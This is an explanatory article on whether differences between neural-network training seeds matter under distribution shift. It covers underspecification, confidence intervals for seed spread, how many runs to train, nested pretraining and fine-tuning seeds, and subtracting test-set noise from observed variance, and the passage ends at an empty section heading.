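# How to judge whether small differences between training seeds matter under distribution shift

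## Why identical training runs differ, and why it is disputed whether this matters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training feeds the network examples in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Several parts of this process depend on random choices made by a random-number generator. The training seed is the number that starts the generator and so fixes those choices. Two runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds produce different models. These models usually classify nearly the same share of examples correctly on data that resemble the training data, but their accuracies can differ more on data from another source. Researchers appear to disagree about whether such gaps are large enough to matter to people who have to choose, publish or deploy one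 of the models.

### What the seed controls

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources of randomness in training. The weights start at random values, and the training examples arrive in shuffled order. Many image pipelines also flip or crop each picture at random (data augmentation), and some networks switch off random units during training (dropout). The seed does not control one further source. Low-level software libraries such as cuDNN, which runs network operations on graphics processors, gain speed by allowing tiny variations in their results. In one test, this variation changed an operation's output by 0.003 percent. A user can turn this behaviour off, which reduces speed by about 15 percent, but cannot seed it, so two runs with the same seed may still differ.

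In an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, each of these sources alone produced nearly as much variation in accuracy as all of them together. They gave each source its own seed, varied the sources one at a time and then all together, and trained 100 copies of a 14-layer image classifier for each condition on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.22 when only cuDNN varied, and 0.26 when everything varied.

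Their explanation is instability. They trained a network twice with the same random choices, changing only one first-layer weight in the second run, by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After one pass through the training data (an epoch), the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, after two by 2.33, and after three by 10.42. Both finished at about 90 percent accuracy, but as different models. Across 100 runs that each changed a random weight by one bit, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, close to that from entirely new starting weights.

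In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023), Jordan repeated the test with a smaller network and a change thousands of times larger. He kept the seed fixed and multiplied one weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the changed and original networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of their test predictions, compared with 5.19 percent for two networks with entirely different seeds. The gap was wider in short runs, where changing the weight produced 7.0 to 7.5 percent disagreement and changing the seed produced about 8.5 percent.

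Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a small discrepancy alters the steps that follow. In a linear model the discrepancy stays negligible because every run descends to the same lowest level of error. Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes to linear models did not alter a single test prediction, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. Differences introduced later in training also matter. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and introduced randomness only afterward, the final models varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start.

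Accuracy hides most of the differences between runs. In the condition where everything varied, two of the networks disagreed on an average of 10.7 percent of the 10,000 test images, or roughly 1,070, while the standard deviation of accuracy was only 26 images. Each network gets some images right that the other gets wrong, and these differences nearly cancel when accuracy is totaled.

### What the spread of scores measures

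An in-distribution test set is drawn from the same source as the training data. A shifted, or out-of-distribution, test set comes from a different source, such as another camera, hospital, language or website. A one-point difference in accuracy means a difference of one percentage point.

Suppose $K$ runs that differ only in seed reach accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_K$ on a test set, with mean $\bar{a}$. Their standard deviation is

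$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}$$

and expresses how far from the mean a run typically lands. This is the observed seed spread. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains one language model to teach another, gives a recent example. Over three seeds, the accuracy of the taught model had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on in-distribution tasks and 2.6 on out-of-distribution ones. Three runs are far too few to show that the second figure is really the larger.

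A second reason to be cautious about an observed spread is that it partly depends on which examples are in the test set. Suppose two models would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of examples but make their mistakes on different ones. Any particular test set will happen to contain more of one model's mistakes than the other's, so their scores will differ although neither is better. Test-set noise is the part of the observed seed spread that comes from scoring on a finite sample. The rest is the genuine seed spread, the standard deviation across seeds of accuracy on the whole distribution the test set came from. Nobody can observe it directly, but Jordan derived a formula that estimates it from the runs' individual predictions.

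### Underspecification and the dispute

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat differences between seeds as a symptom of a wider problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well in distribution but behave differently out of distribution. The training data and the usual test do not contain enough information to choose among these models, so the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the seed.

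D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and this difference is all that can be estimated from the case counts. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.4 with five both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts a peak with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second predicts about 15 percent. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on the starting value of $D$, which a modeller may have chosen for convenience.

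In neural networks, the seed plays the role of that starting value. In one experiment, the researchers trained BERT, a language model that practitioners adapt to specific tasks, from scratch with five seeds. They then adapted each of the five models 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent on the ordinary test. The researchers also tested them on sentences designed to reveal whether a model relies on stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the seeds, and was almost unrelated to accuracy on the ordinary test. In the image classifiers and medical systems they examined, results also varied more between seeds on some tests with altered or unfamiliar data than on the ordinary test.

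They conclude that a good score on held-out data from the training source is not enough to make a model credible, meaning that it "can be trusted in practice". *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) explains for a general audience that a pipeline may be able to produce a model that meets every requirement without guaranteeing that it will return that model. This differs from the more familiar worry that all models do worse on new data. If a shift lowers every seed's score by the same ten points, the training data may be at fault, but the drop does not depend on the seed.

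Jordan's paper seemed to take the opposite view. Its first version, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), called variance between runs "harmless and inevitable" in its subtitle. The word "harmless" was based on the finding that, in standard image-classification training, nearly all of the observed spread on familiar data is test-set noise. Someone who reruns training until a seed scores well therefore gets a model that suits that test set but has almost no advantage on fresh examples from the same source.

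The claim that this variation is inevitable rested on training's sensitivity to a single weight and on a property of large groups of trained networks. Of the images that 30 to 40 percent of the networks label "dog", for example, about 30 to 40 percent are dogs. If every run made identical predictions, all the networks would agree on every label, including the wrong ones, so the property could hold only if they made no mistakes. Where the property holds for imperfect networks, test scores must therefore vary somewhat from run to run.

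Jordan already noted a caveat to the title in that first version. He found significant genuine differences between runs on image collections shifted away from the training data. In the revised paper, he dropped both adjectives from the title and listed shifted test data as one of two exceptions to the main result. The other exception is unstable training, such as adapting the larger version of BERT to a small task, where seeds can differ genuinely even on familiar data.

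The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compare models that perform almost equally well on the training distribution. Jordan's result would lead one to expect such similar performance, and Jordan's shifted data also show the extra variation that concerns D'Amour and colleagues. Underspecification suggests that this pattern arises because training pushes every run towards low error on the training distribution but does much less to constrain how the network treats inputs that are rare or absent there. Runs would then perform about equally well on the training distribution but could differ on those other inputs. Jordan measured the effect but says that its cause is unknown.

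The disagreement is over which data should be used to judge whether seed differences matter. If a model will only be used on inputs like its training data, the differences between runs of a well-behaved training procedure can fairly be called harmless. If the inputs will come from a different distribution, results on data like the training set are not enough to show that the differences are harmless. A real difference on a shifted test set is not enough to show that they matter, because it may be too small to affect any decision, or the test set may be very unlike the data the model will be used on.

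### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Some of the apparent conflict over seeds comes from treating separate questions as one.

*Do two given models differ?* Both models have already been trained, and the question is whether one is more accurate than the other on a given kind of data. Scoring both on more examples makes the answer more precise, but training more models does not. The result applies only to those two sets of weights. D'Amour and colleagues make the same point about stress tests, their term for evaluations that probe specific behaviour beyond ordinary accuracy. A stress test result from one trained model applies to that model, and a claim about the training method needs several seeds.

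The genuine seed spread measures how much results vary under one recipe, meaning everything about the training except the seed. More test examples cannot substitute for more runs when estimating it. *The FID Lottery* (2026) shows this for an image generator trained with 25 seeds and scored by FID, a measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. The score had a standard deviation of 0.438 across retrained models, and 0.137 across fresh sets of pictures from the same model. Generating ten times as many pictures would shrink the second figure but not the first. The result is also a reason not to extend claims that seed variation is harmless from image classifiers to other systems, although the variation between seeds was only about 1.3 percent of the average score.

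Asking whether recipe A is better than recipe B means comparing their average scores over all the seeds they might have used. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an easy mistake in this comparison. The researchers had been training each recipe once and taking the lower score as proof of the worse recipe, which assumes that a rerun would return the same score. When they varied only the seed, the variation from training was roughly twice as large as the sampling error usually quoted for such comparisons.

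Two training recipes may perform equally well on average even when individual models trained with them differ considerably, and a recipe with a better average may also vary more between seeds. Whether small seed differences matter is mainly a question about how much the results of one recipe vary. It becomes a question about particular models when someone has to choose one to deploy.

### An example

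In a hypothetical case, a company trains ten classifiers to flag harmful posts, changing only the random seed. It tests all ten on posts from the platform that supplied the training data and on posts from a platform it has just acquired.

| | Familiar posts | Posts from the new platform |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of test set | In-distribution | Shifted |
| Number of posts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Number of seeds | 10 | 10 |
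| Mean accuracy | 94.0% | 82.0% |
| Observed seed spread | 0.20 points | 0.90 points |

The 12-point fall in mean accuracy on the new platform is the larger problem, but choosing another seed will not fix it. The spread between seeds also becomes 4.5 times as wide, rising from 0.20 to 0.90 points. In posts, that is 20 of the 10,000 in the original test set and 18 of the 2,000 in the new one. The wider spread looks like underspecification, but a smaller test set also produces more noise. The table alone cannot show how much of the 0.90 points reflects real differences between seeds.

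To reach a verdict, the company has to work through these steps:

1. Decide how many seeds to run and which sources of chance to vary.
2. Remove the test-set noise from each observed spread, to estimate the genuine one.
3. Express the genuine spread as an effect size that people can interpret, such as the difference to expect between two randomly chosen seeds.
4. Choose what to compare that difference with, for example the spread on familiar posts or the gain from a better recipe.
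5. Allow for how far the test posts have shifted from the training data, and for how well they represent the posts that the classifier will meet.
6. Set the result against a margin, the smallest difference in accuracy that would change the decision.

The company applies the margin last but must set it before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to justify calling 0.90 points either too large or too small to matter.

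## How many seeds to run and what to vary

If the company in the example trained another ten classifiers with the same recipe, it would get a different observed seed spread, perhaps 0.7 or 1.2 points instead of 0.90. Ten runs give only a rough measure of how much a recipe varies, and three runs give almost no information about it. The observed spread also depends on which random choices change between runs. If every run starts from the same downloaded language model, the spread doesn't include the variation that would come from training that model again.

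### How precisely a few runs measure a spread

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores that an unlimited number of seeds would produce on the same test set. The observed seed spread $s$ estimates $\sigma$ from $K$ runs. If the runs are independent and their scores are normally distributed, $(K-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of $K-1$ independent squared draws from a standard normal distribution. There are $K-1$ degrees of freedom rather than $K$ because $s$ is computed from the scores' deviations from their own average, and these sum to zero, so any $K-1$ of them determine the last.

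With ten runs, the quantity lies between 2.70 and 19.02 in 95 percent of experiments. Solving for $\sigma$ gives a 95 percent interval:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

Here $\chi^2_{0.025}$ and $\chi^2_{0.975}$ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the distribution.

| Seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit | Interval if the observed spread is 0.90 points |
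|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s | 0.47 to 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s | 0.54 to 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.83 × s | 0.62 to 1.64 |
| 50 | 0.84 × s | 1.25 × s | 0.75 to 1.12 |

The upper limits are so high for small $K$ because three runs often land close together by chance, even when the recipe's results vary a lot. The standard deviation of 2.6 points that *Sherpa* reported from three seeds on out-of-distribution tasks is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.4 to 16 points. The relative error of $s$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{2(K-1)}$, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

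With the company's ten seeds, the interval for the spread is 0.14 to 0.37 points on familiar posts and 0.62 to 1.64 points on the new platform. These intervals do not overlap, so the wider spread on the new platform is unlikely to be due to an unlucky set of seeds, though it could still be due to test-set noise.

Researchers who test many recipes can pool their runs to estimate how much results vary between seeds. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares 16 configurations of a small language model, with five runs of one configuration and two of each of the others. The five runs contribute four degrees of freedom and each pair contributes one, for a total of 19, as many as 20 runs of a single recipe would give. The pooled standard deviation of the loss was 0.0036. With one seed per configuration, this implies a standard error of about 0.0018 for the effect of a single change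 to the model. An earlier estimate of this standard error, which used one seed and assumed that most of the changes had no effect, was 0.0102. Pooling assumes that the loss varies equally between seeds in every configuration, and two seeds per configuration are too few to check this.

### When the interval fails

The chi-squared interval relies on normality much more heavily than the familiar interval for an average does. For independent runs, the variance of $s^2$ is

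$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2) = \sigma^4\left(\frac{2}{K-1} + \frac{\kappa}{K}\right)$$

where $\kappa$, the excess kurtosis, measures how often extreme values occur and is zero for a normal distribution. More runs do not make the $\kappa$ term negligible beside the other one, because both shrink at about the same rate.

If the runs fall into two tight clusters of equal size, $\kappa$ is close to −2 and the interval is wider than it needs to be. But the standard deviation describes such runs poorly, because every score is about one standard deviation above or below the mean.

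A small second cluster of runs is more dangerous. Suppose that 19 runs in 20 vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other one collapses by 10 points. The true standard deviation across all runs is then about 2.2 points. Ten seeds will include no collapsed run 60 percent of the time, and the company would then measure a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, with an upper confidence limit near 0.9. The nominal 95 percent interval would therefore exclude the true value more often than not.

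Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied 278 small models that differed only in seed. After further training on a new task, 15 of them generalised well, while 216 scored no higher than a threshold that the researchers set just above what models could reach without the relevant knowledge. A random sample of ten of these seeds would miss all 15 good ones 57 percent of the time.

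It helps to plot the individual scores and to estimate the chance of a rare outcome separately. If none of ten runs collapses, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the collapse rate is still about 26 percent. If none of thirty runs collapses, it is about 10 percent.

### More test examples do not replace more seeds

A larger test set makes each run's score more precise but doesn't increase the number of runs. With a million labelled posts, the company's ten-seed interval would still extend from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate.

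Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show how an interval computed from test examples can mislead. They adapted a vision-language model to pick the one true statement about a picture from a set of three. With a single seed, its error on 1,000 test items was 4.9 percent after training on 2,000 examples and 3.9 percent after training on 2,348. To see whether the improvement was real, they resampled the test items many times. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 0.1 to 2.0 points, which excludes zero.

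They then retrained the model with three new seeds at each training-set size, keeping the examples at each size fixed so that only the starting values, the order of the examples and other random choices in training varied between seeds. The improvement disappeared, with average error at 3.97 percent for 2,000 examples, 4.03 percent for 2,348, and 4.07 percent for both 2,600 and 3,000.

The original interval was valid for those two particular models. Resampling the items held both sets of weights fixed, so the interval did not account for the possibility that the 2,000-example run was unlucky. As Hoque and Hossain note, three seeds per size rule out only large effects, so extra data may still help a little.

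Their runs also show how much a standard deviation from three seeds can change when one more run is added. The new runs with 2,000 examples had errors of 3.9, 3.9 and 4.1 percent, a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Adding the original run, at 4.9 percent, raises it fourfold to 0.48 points, which is still inside the interval that the chi-squared formula gives for three seeds.

### Which source of variation each extra run, item or repeat reduces

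A score can vary for four reasons, and each has a different remedy. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) separated these sources of variation for two types of agent that learned to find a red ball in a small grid world. He trained each type with 30 seeds and tested every agent on the same 64 test maps. Because the agents choose their moves partly at random, he repeated the test three times with the weights frozen.

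Write $y_{kir}$ for the outcome of seed $k$ on item $i$ in repeat $r$. The model is

$$y_{kir} = \mu + a_k + b_i + (ab)_{ki} + e_{kir}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_k$ is the effect of the seed and $b_i$ the effect of the item. The term $(ab)_{ki}$ allows a seed to do unusually well or badly on a particular item, and $e_{kir}$ is the randomness of a single evaluation. The HALDETECT runs illustrate the two terms that involve items. All nine new runs whose predictions the researchers kept missed the same 18 items, which were simply hard. Two of the runs had equal error rates but disagreed on 17 items, which is a seed-by-item effect.

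If each effect is independent of the others, the variance of the average score over $K$ seeds, $N$ items and $R$ repeats is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed×item}}}{KN} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{KNR} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}$$

| Term | More seeds | More items | More repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | reduce it | no effect | no effect |
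| Seed by item | reduce it | reduce it | no effect |
| Evaluation noise | reduce it | reduce it | reduce it |
| Item | no effect | reduce it | no effect |

The item term matters for claims about new items. When two recipes are evaluated on the same fixed test set, it affects both equally and cancels in the comparison. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same input has no evaluation noise, so repeating the evaluation is pointless.

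The formula describes the uncertainty of an average. The spread between seeds behaves differently, because the variance of a single run's score on a fixed test set is

$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed×item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{NR}$$

The observed seed spread estimates $\sqrt{V}$, and the genuine seed spread is $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$. Evaluating on more items brings $\sqrt{V}$ closer to $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of $V$ but does not reduce it.

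For the simpler type of agent, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, Reveron-Fonseca found a variance of 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0184 for seed by map, 0.1313 for evaluation noise and 0.0911 for maps. With 64 maps and one evaluation, $\sqrt{V}$ is 7.4 points. Three evaluations would lower it to 6.5 points, and ten times as many maps would lower it to 5.9. Further testing could not lower it below 5.7, the part that comes from the seeds. For a claim about new maps, the map term alone gives the average over the 64 maps an uncertainty of plus or minus 7.4 points, however many agents he trains.

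How much it helps to repeat evaluations also depends on the measure. For the difference in success rate between the two types of agent, evaluating each run three times instead of once would reduce the seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap only from 11 to 9. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded a yes-or-no verdict on whether each run had learned the task. Evaluation noise caused 76 percent of the variation in that verdict, and three evaluations would reduce the seeds needed from 93 to 46.

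### Pairing runs by seed

When researchers compare two recipes, they often train both with the same list of seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. If recipes A and B have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and their scores have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of one difference is

$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if $\rho$ is positive, that is, if a seed that scores well with one recipe also tends to score well with the other.

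Pairing runs by seed made almost no difference in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment. The two types of agent had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the difference between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 12.0. The interval he reports for the paired gap implies about 12.2. This is probably because the same seed does not give two different networks matching starting weights. Even where the networks match, Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests that training can soon erase what two runs had in common.

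Pairing has a better chance when the runs share something that lasts, such as a pretrained model or a sample of training data. In a simulation of computer systems, the seed can fix the entire workload that two schedulers have to handle. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends starting with a pilot of about ten seeds and using the standard deviation of the per-seed differences, $s_d$, to plan the main experiment. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the approximate number of pairs is

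$$K \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Suppose the company wants to test a new recipe on the acquired platform, each recipe has a spread of 0.90 points, and the two recipes' scores are uncorrelated. Then $s_d$ is about 1.27 points, and the company would need 13 pairs to detect a 1-point improvement and 51 to detect half a point. But a pilot of ten pairs gives only a rough estimate of $K$, because $K$ depends on the square of a standard deviation that is itself uncertain. If the estimate is 20 pairs, its 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 67.

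Sharing randomness across configurations can mislead an analysis that ignores it. The configurations in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used the same streams of training data, so their errors may have been correlated. Two seeds are too few to measure that correlation, so the paper reports each seed's results as well as the average.

### Pretrained models have two levels of seeds

Developers usually build a language classifier in two stages. Pretraining produces a general model, or checkpoint, from a large body of text, and fine-tuning adapts it to a task. Each stage has its own seed. The runs form a nested design, because each fine-tuning run belongs to one checkpoint:

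$$y_{ij} = \mu + p_i + f_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the effect of pretraining seed $i$, and $f_{ij}$ is the effect of fine-tuning seed $j$ on checkpoint $i$. The total variance is $\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_F^2$. Someone who fine-tunes a single checkpoint many times measures only $\sigma_F^2$.

D'Amour and colleagues used such a design in the BERT experiment, with five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning runs for each. Besides the pronoun task, they fine-tuned the models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They summarised the results with an $F$ statistic, which compares the variation between checkpoints with the variation among fine-tuning runs of the same checkpoint. With 20 runs per checkpoint, its value is near $1 + 20\sigma_P^2/\sigma_F^2$, so the pretraining seed's share of the variance is roughly $(F-1)/(F+19)$. Applying this conversion to their figures gives:

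| Test | F | Share due to pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, same genres as training | 1.71 | 3% |
| Sentence inference, other genres | 20.18 | 49% |
| Inference where word-overlap shortcuts fail (HANS) | 4.95 | 16% |
| Inference with added spelling errors, same genres | 25.11 | 55% |
| Pronoun task, accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronoun task, reliance on stereotypes | 7.91 | 26% |

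The choice of checkpoint hardly mattered on text from the training genres, but it accounted for 55 percent of the variance on text from other genres. A large share of the variance does not imply a large difference in accuracy, which stayed within a range of one point on both of these tests and on the pronoun task, where the share was 71 percent. The shares are also imprecise because they rest on only five checkpoints. Assuming normality, the 55 percent could be anything from 28 to 91 percent. D'Amour and colleagues give significance levels only as a guide to scale, since they doubt that the data meet the test's assumptions.

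Yang and Park used far more pretraining seeds, but in an artificial setting. Their small models learned relations such as distances among 5,175 cities, which appeared in the training text only as codes. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between pairs of cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on examples that mixed the two groups. The median model scored 89 percent on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning. On the mixed examples, scores ranged from 7 to 50 percent, although the pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a 5 percent band. The range was still 8 to 45 percent when the researchers fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss.

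To separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 percent of the variance. That figure is probably too high for models in general, because they chose the seven to cover the whole range from bad to excellent. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6 percent. The standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretraining seeds and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds.

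Varying only the fine-tuning seed can miss most of the spread. In the random sample, doing so would give a typical standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with about 4.2 for the full spread. The measured spread also depends on which checkpoint the researcher uses. Across 14 fine-tuning seeds, two poor checkpoints varied by only 3 and 5 points from lowest to highest, while three borderline ones varied by 17 to 21.

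There is less evidence from ordinary language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten public versions of Pythia-410M, which differ only in pretraining seed, to answer questions that require combining two facts. On questions about people for whom the models had seen no such question, accuracy ranged from 30 to 54 percent. They fine-tuned each version only once in this comparison, so the range includes variation from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

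### Dividing runs between the two stages

With $I$ pretraining seeds and $J$ fine-tuning runs for each, the variance of the average is $\sigma_P^2/I + \sigma_F^2/(IJ)$. For a fixed total number of runs, this variance is smallest when every run has its own pretraining seed. On the test with spelling errors, where pretraining accounted for about 55 percent of the variance, D'Amour and colleagues' 100 runs estimate the average only about as precisely as nine independent runs would.

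Public collections of checkpoints make it practical to vary the pretraining seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions of the smaller BERT model, each pretrained with a different seed, and a resampling method for calculating uncertainty across them. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses these checkpoints with a single fine-tuning seed. On all three tasks it examines, the variance across the 25 runs was within 20 percent of the total variance in a larger set with five fine-tuning seeds per checkpoint. Fixing the fine-tuning seed therefore had little effect on the measured variance, although fixing the pretraining seed can leave out much of it.

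If researchers have to pretrain the models themselves, cost changes the balance. Let one pretraining run cost $c_P$ and one fine-tuning run $c_F$. The most economical number of fine-tuning runs per checkpoint is

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_F}\cdot\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_P^2}}$$

Yang and Park's pretraining took about 20 times as many steps as fine-tuning, and the variance ratio in their random sample was 0.34. Together, these figures give two or three fine-tuning runs per checkpoint. If pretraining took 1,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning, the same variance ratio would give 18 runs per checkpoint.

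### Which random choices to include

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) compared how much results vary with the sample of training data, data augmentation, starting weights, dropout and data order. For each source, they changed the seed 200 times and held the others fixed. Redrawing the data sample produced the most variation. Varying only the starting weights can therefore understate how much results would differ if someone repeated the study with fresh data.

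Later work suggests that it matters less which source of randomness is varied within a single training stage. Summers and Dinneen found that varying either the starting weights or the data order alone produced nearly the full spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of its loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs for each are too few to tell which source has the larger effect.

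Yang and Park offer a possible reason. They took the starting weights and data orders from ten runs and trained every combination of the two. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. The score depended on the pairing, so changing either part amounted to drawing a new seed. They trained each combination only once, so the finding is tentative.

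Seed runs should vary the random choices that could differ in the situation the result is meant to cover. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used the seed to vary the starting values of the weights added in fine-tuning and the order of the data, and kept the training text and all settings the same. This variation is right for judging changes to the fine-tuning recipe on one base model, but too narrow for a claim about base models in general.

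If the company fine-tunes its ten classifiers from one language model and plans to keep that model, it only needs to vary the fine-tuning seed. If it expects to replace the language model, it should fine-tune from several checkpoints. If it retrains every few months on newly collected posts, it should also redraw the training sample and run two or more seeds per sample, so that it can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed.

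## Separating real differences between models from test-set noise

To estimate how much of the 0.90-point spread on the new platform is test-set noise, the company needs a record of which posts each run got wrong, in addition to the ten accuracy scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, derives a formula for estimating the genuine seed spread from this record.

### How noise enters the observed spread

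Let $e_{ki}$ be 1 if run $k$ gets example $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The run's error rate on $n$ examples is the average of these values. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the two have the same variance across seeds. The variance of an average splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} e_{ki}\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}_k(e_{ki}) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}_k(e_{ki}, e_{kj})$$

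The subscript $k$ means that only the seed varies while the examples stay fixed. If a share $p$ of all runs gets an example wrong, that example has variance $p(1-p)$. The variance is zero when every run gives the same answer and is highest, at 0.25, when the runs split evenly. The covariance of two examples is positive when runs that miss one also tend to miss the other.

Now suppose that the $n$ examples are themselves a random sample from some distribution, and let $v$ be the mean per-example variance over that whole distribution. The first sum has $n$ terms, each with expected value $v$. The second has $n(n-1)$ terms, and each has the genuine variance $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ as its expected value. To see why, apply the same expansion to a run's accuracy on the whole distribution, which is an average over an unlimited number of examples. The individual variances then carry no weight, and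 only the average covariance between two independently drawn examples remains. A run that is better overall does better on unrelated examples at the same time. Putting the two sums together gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{v}{n}$$

where $s$ is the observed seed spread. Since $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ can never exceed $v$, the observed variance overestimates the genuine one on average, and the excess shrinks as the test set grows.

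Rearranging the equation gives an estimator:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(s^2 - \frac{\hat v}{n}\right)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the mean per-example variance on the test set. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated draws of seeds and test examples. Jordan proves this for any score that is an average over examples, including regression errors. Reveron-Fonseca's analysis of seeds, items and evaluation noise reduces to the same estimator when each run is evaluated once.

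With few runs, the per-example variances need the divisor $K-1$, like the observed variance. An example that $m$ of $K$ runs get wrong then contributes $m(K-m)/(K(K-1))$. Using $p(1-p)$ instead would understate the noise by a tenth with ten runs. The estimator can also be written as the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of different examples, divided by $n(n-1)$. Jordan's appendix gives half that divisor, which would double the result.

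### The usual standard error is the wrong noise term

The variance of a proportion, $a(1-a)/n$ for accuracy $a$ on $n$ posts, is the wrong amount to subtract from the variance among the ten classifiers' scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends its square root as the standard error of a single model's score when answers are either right or wrong. That standard error describes how far the score might move with a new set of test questions. But all ten classifiers are tested on the same posts, so an unusually hard batch lowers all their scores together without spreading them apart.

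*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also points out that, for language models, varying only the training seed does not reveal the noise from the choice of questions.

At 82 percent accuracy on 2,000 posts, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives 0.86 points. Subtracting the square of that from the company's observed variance would leave a real spread between models of only 0.27 points, less than half the correct estimate. In Jordan's main experiment on CIFAR-10, the variance given by the same formula was about 2.5 times the variance he observed between runs.

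### When the estimate is negative

The observed variance can fall below the noise term by chance, which makes the estimate negative. If there are no real differences between seeds, this happens in slightly more than half of ten-seed experiments. Reveron-Fonseca reports negative estimates as zero, which is sensible because a variance cannot be negative.

An estimate of zero does not show that all seeds are equally good, so it should come with an upper limit. Suppose the company had observed a spread of 0.15 points on familiar posts, with a mean per-example variance of 0.03. The estimate would be negative, but the data would still be compatible with a real spread of up to about 0.21 points.

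Negative estimates should be kept until after averaging over several recipes or test sets, because setting each one to zero first would push the average up. If estimates are repeatedly negative, it is worth checking whether someone chose the runs by their scores on the same test set, since this would make the scores artificially similar.

### Image classifiers trained for different lengths of time

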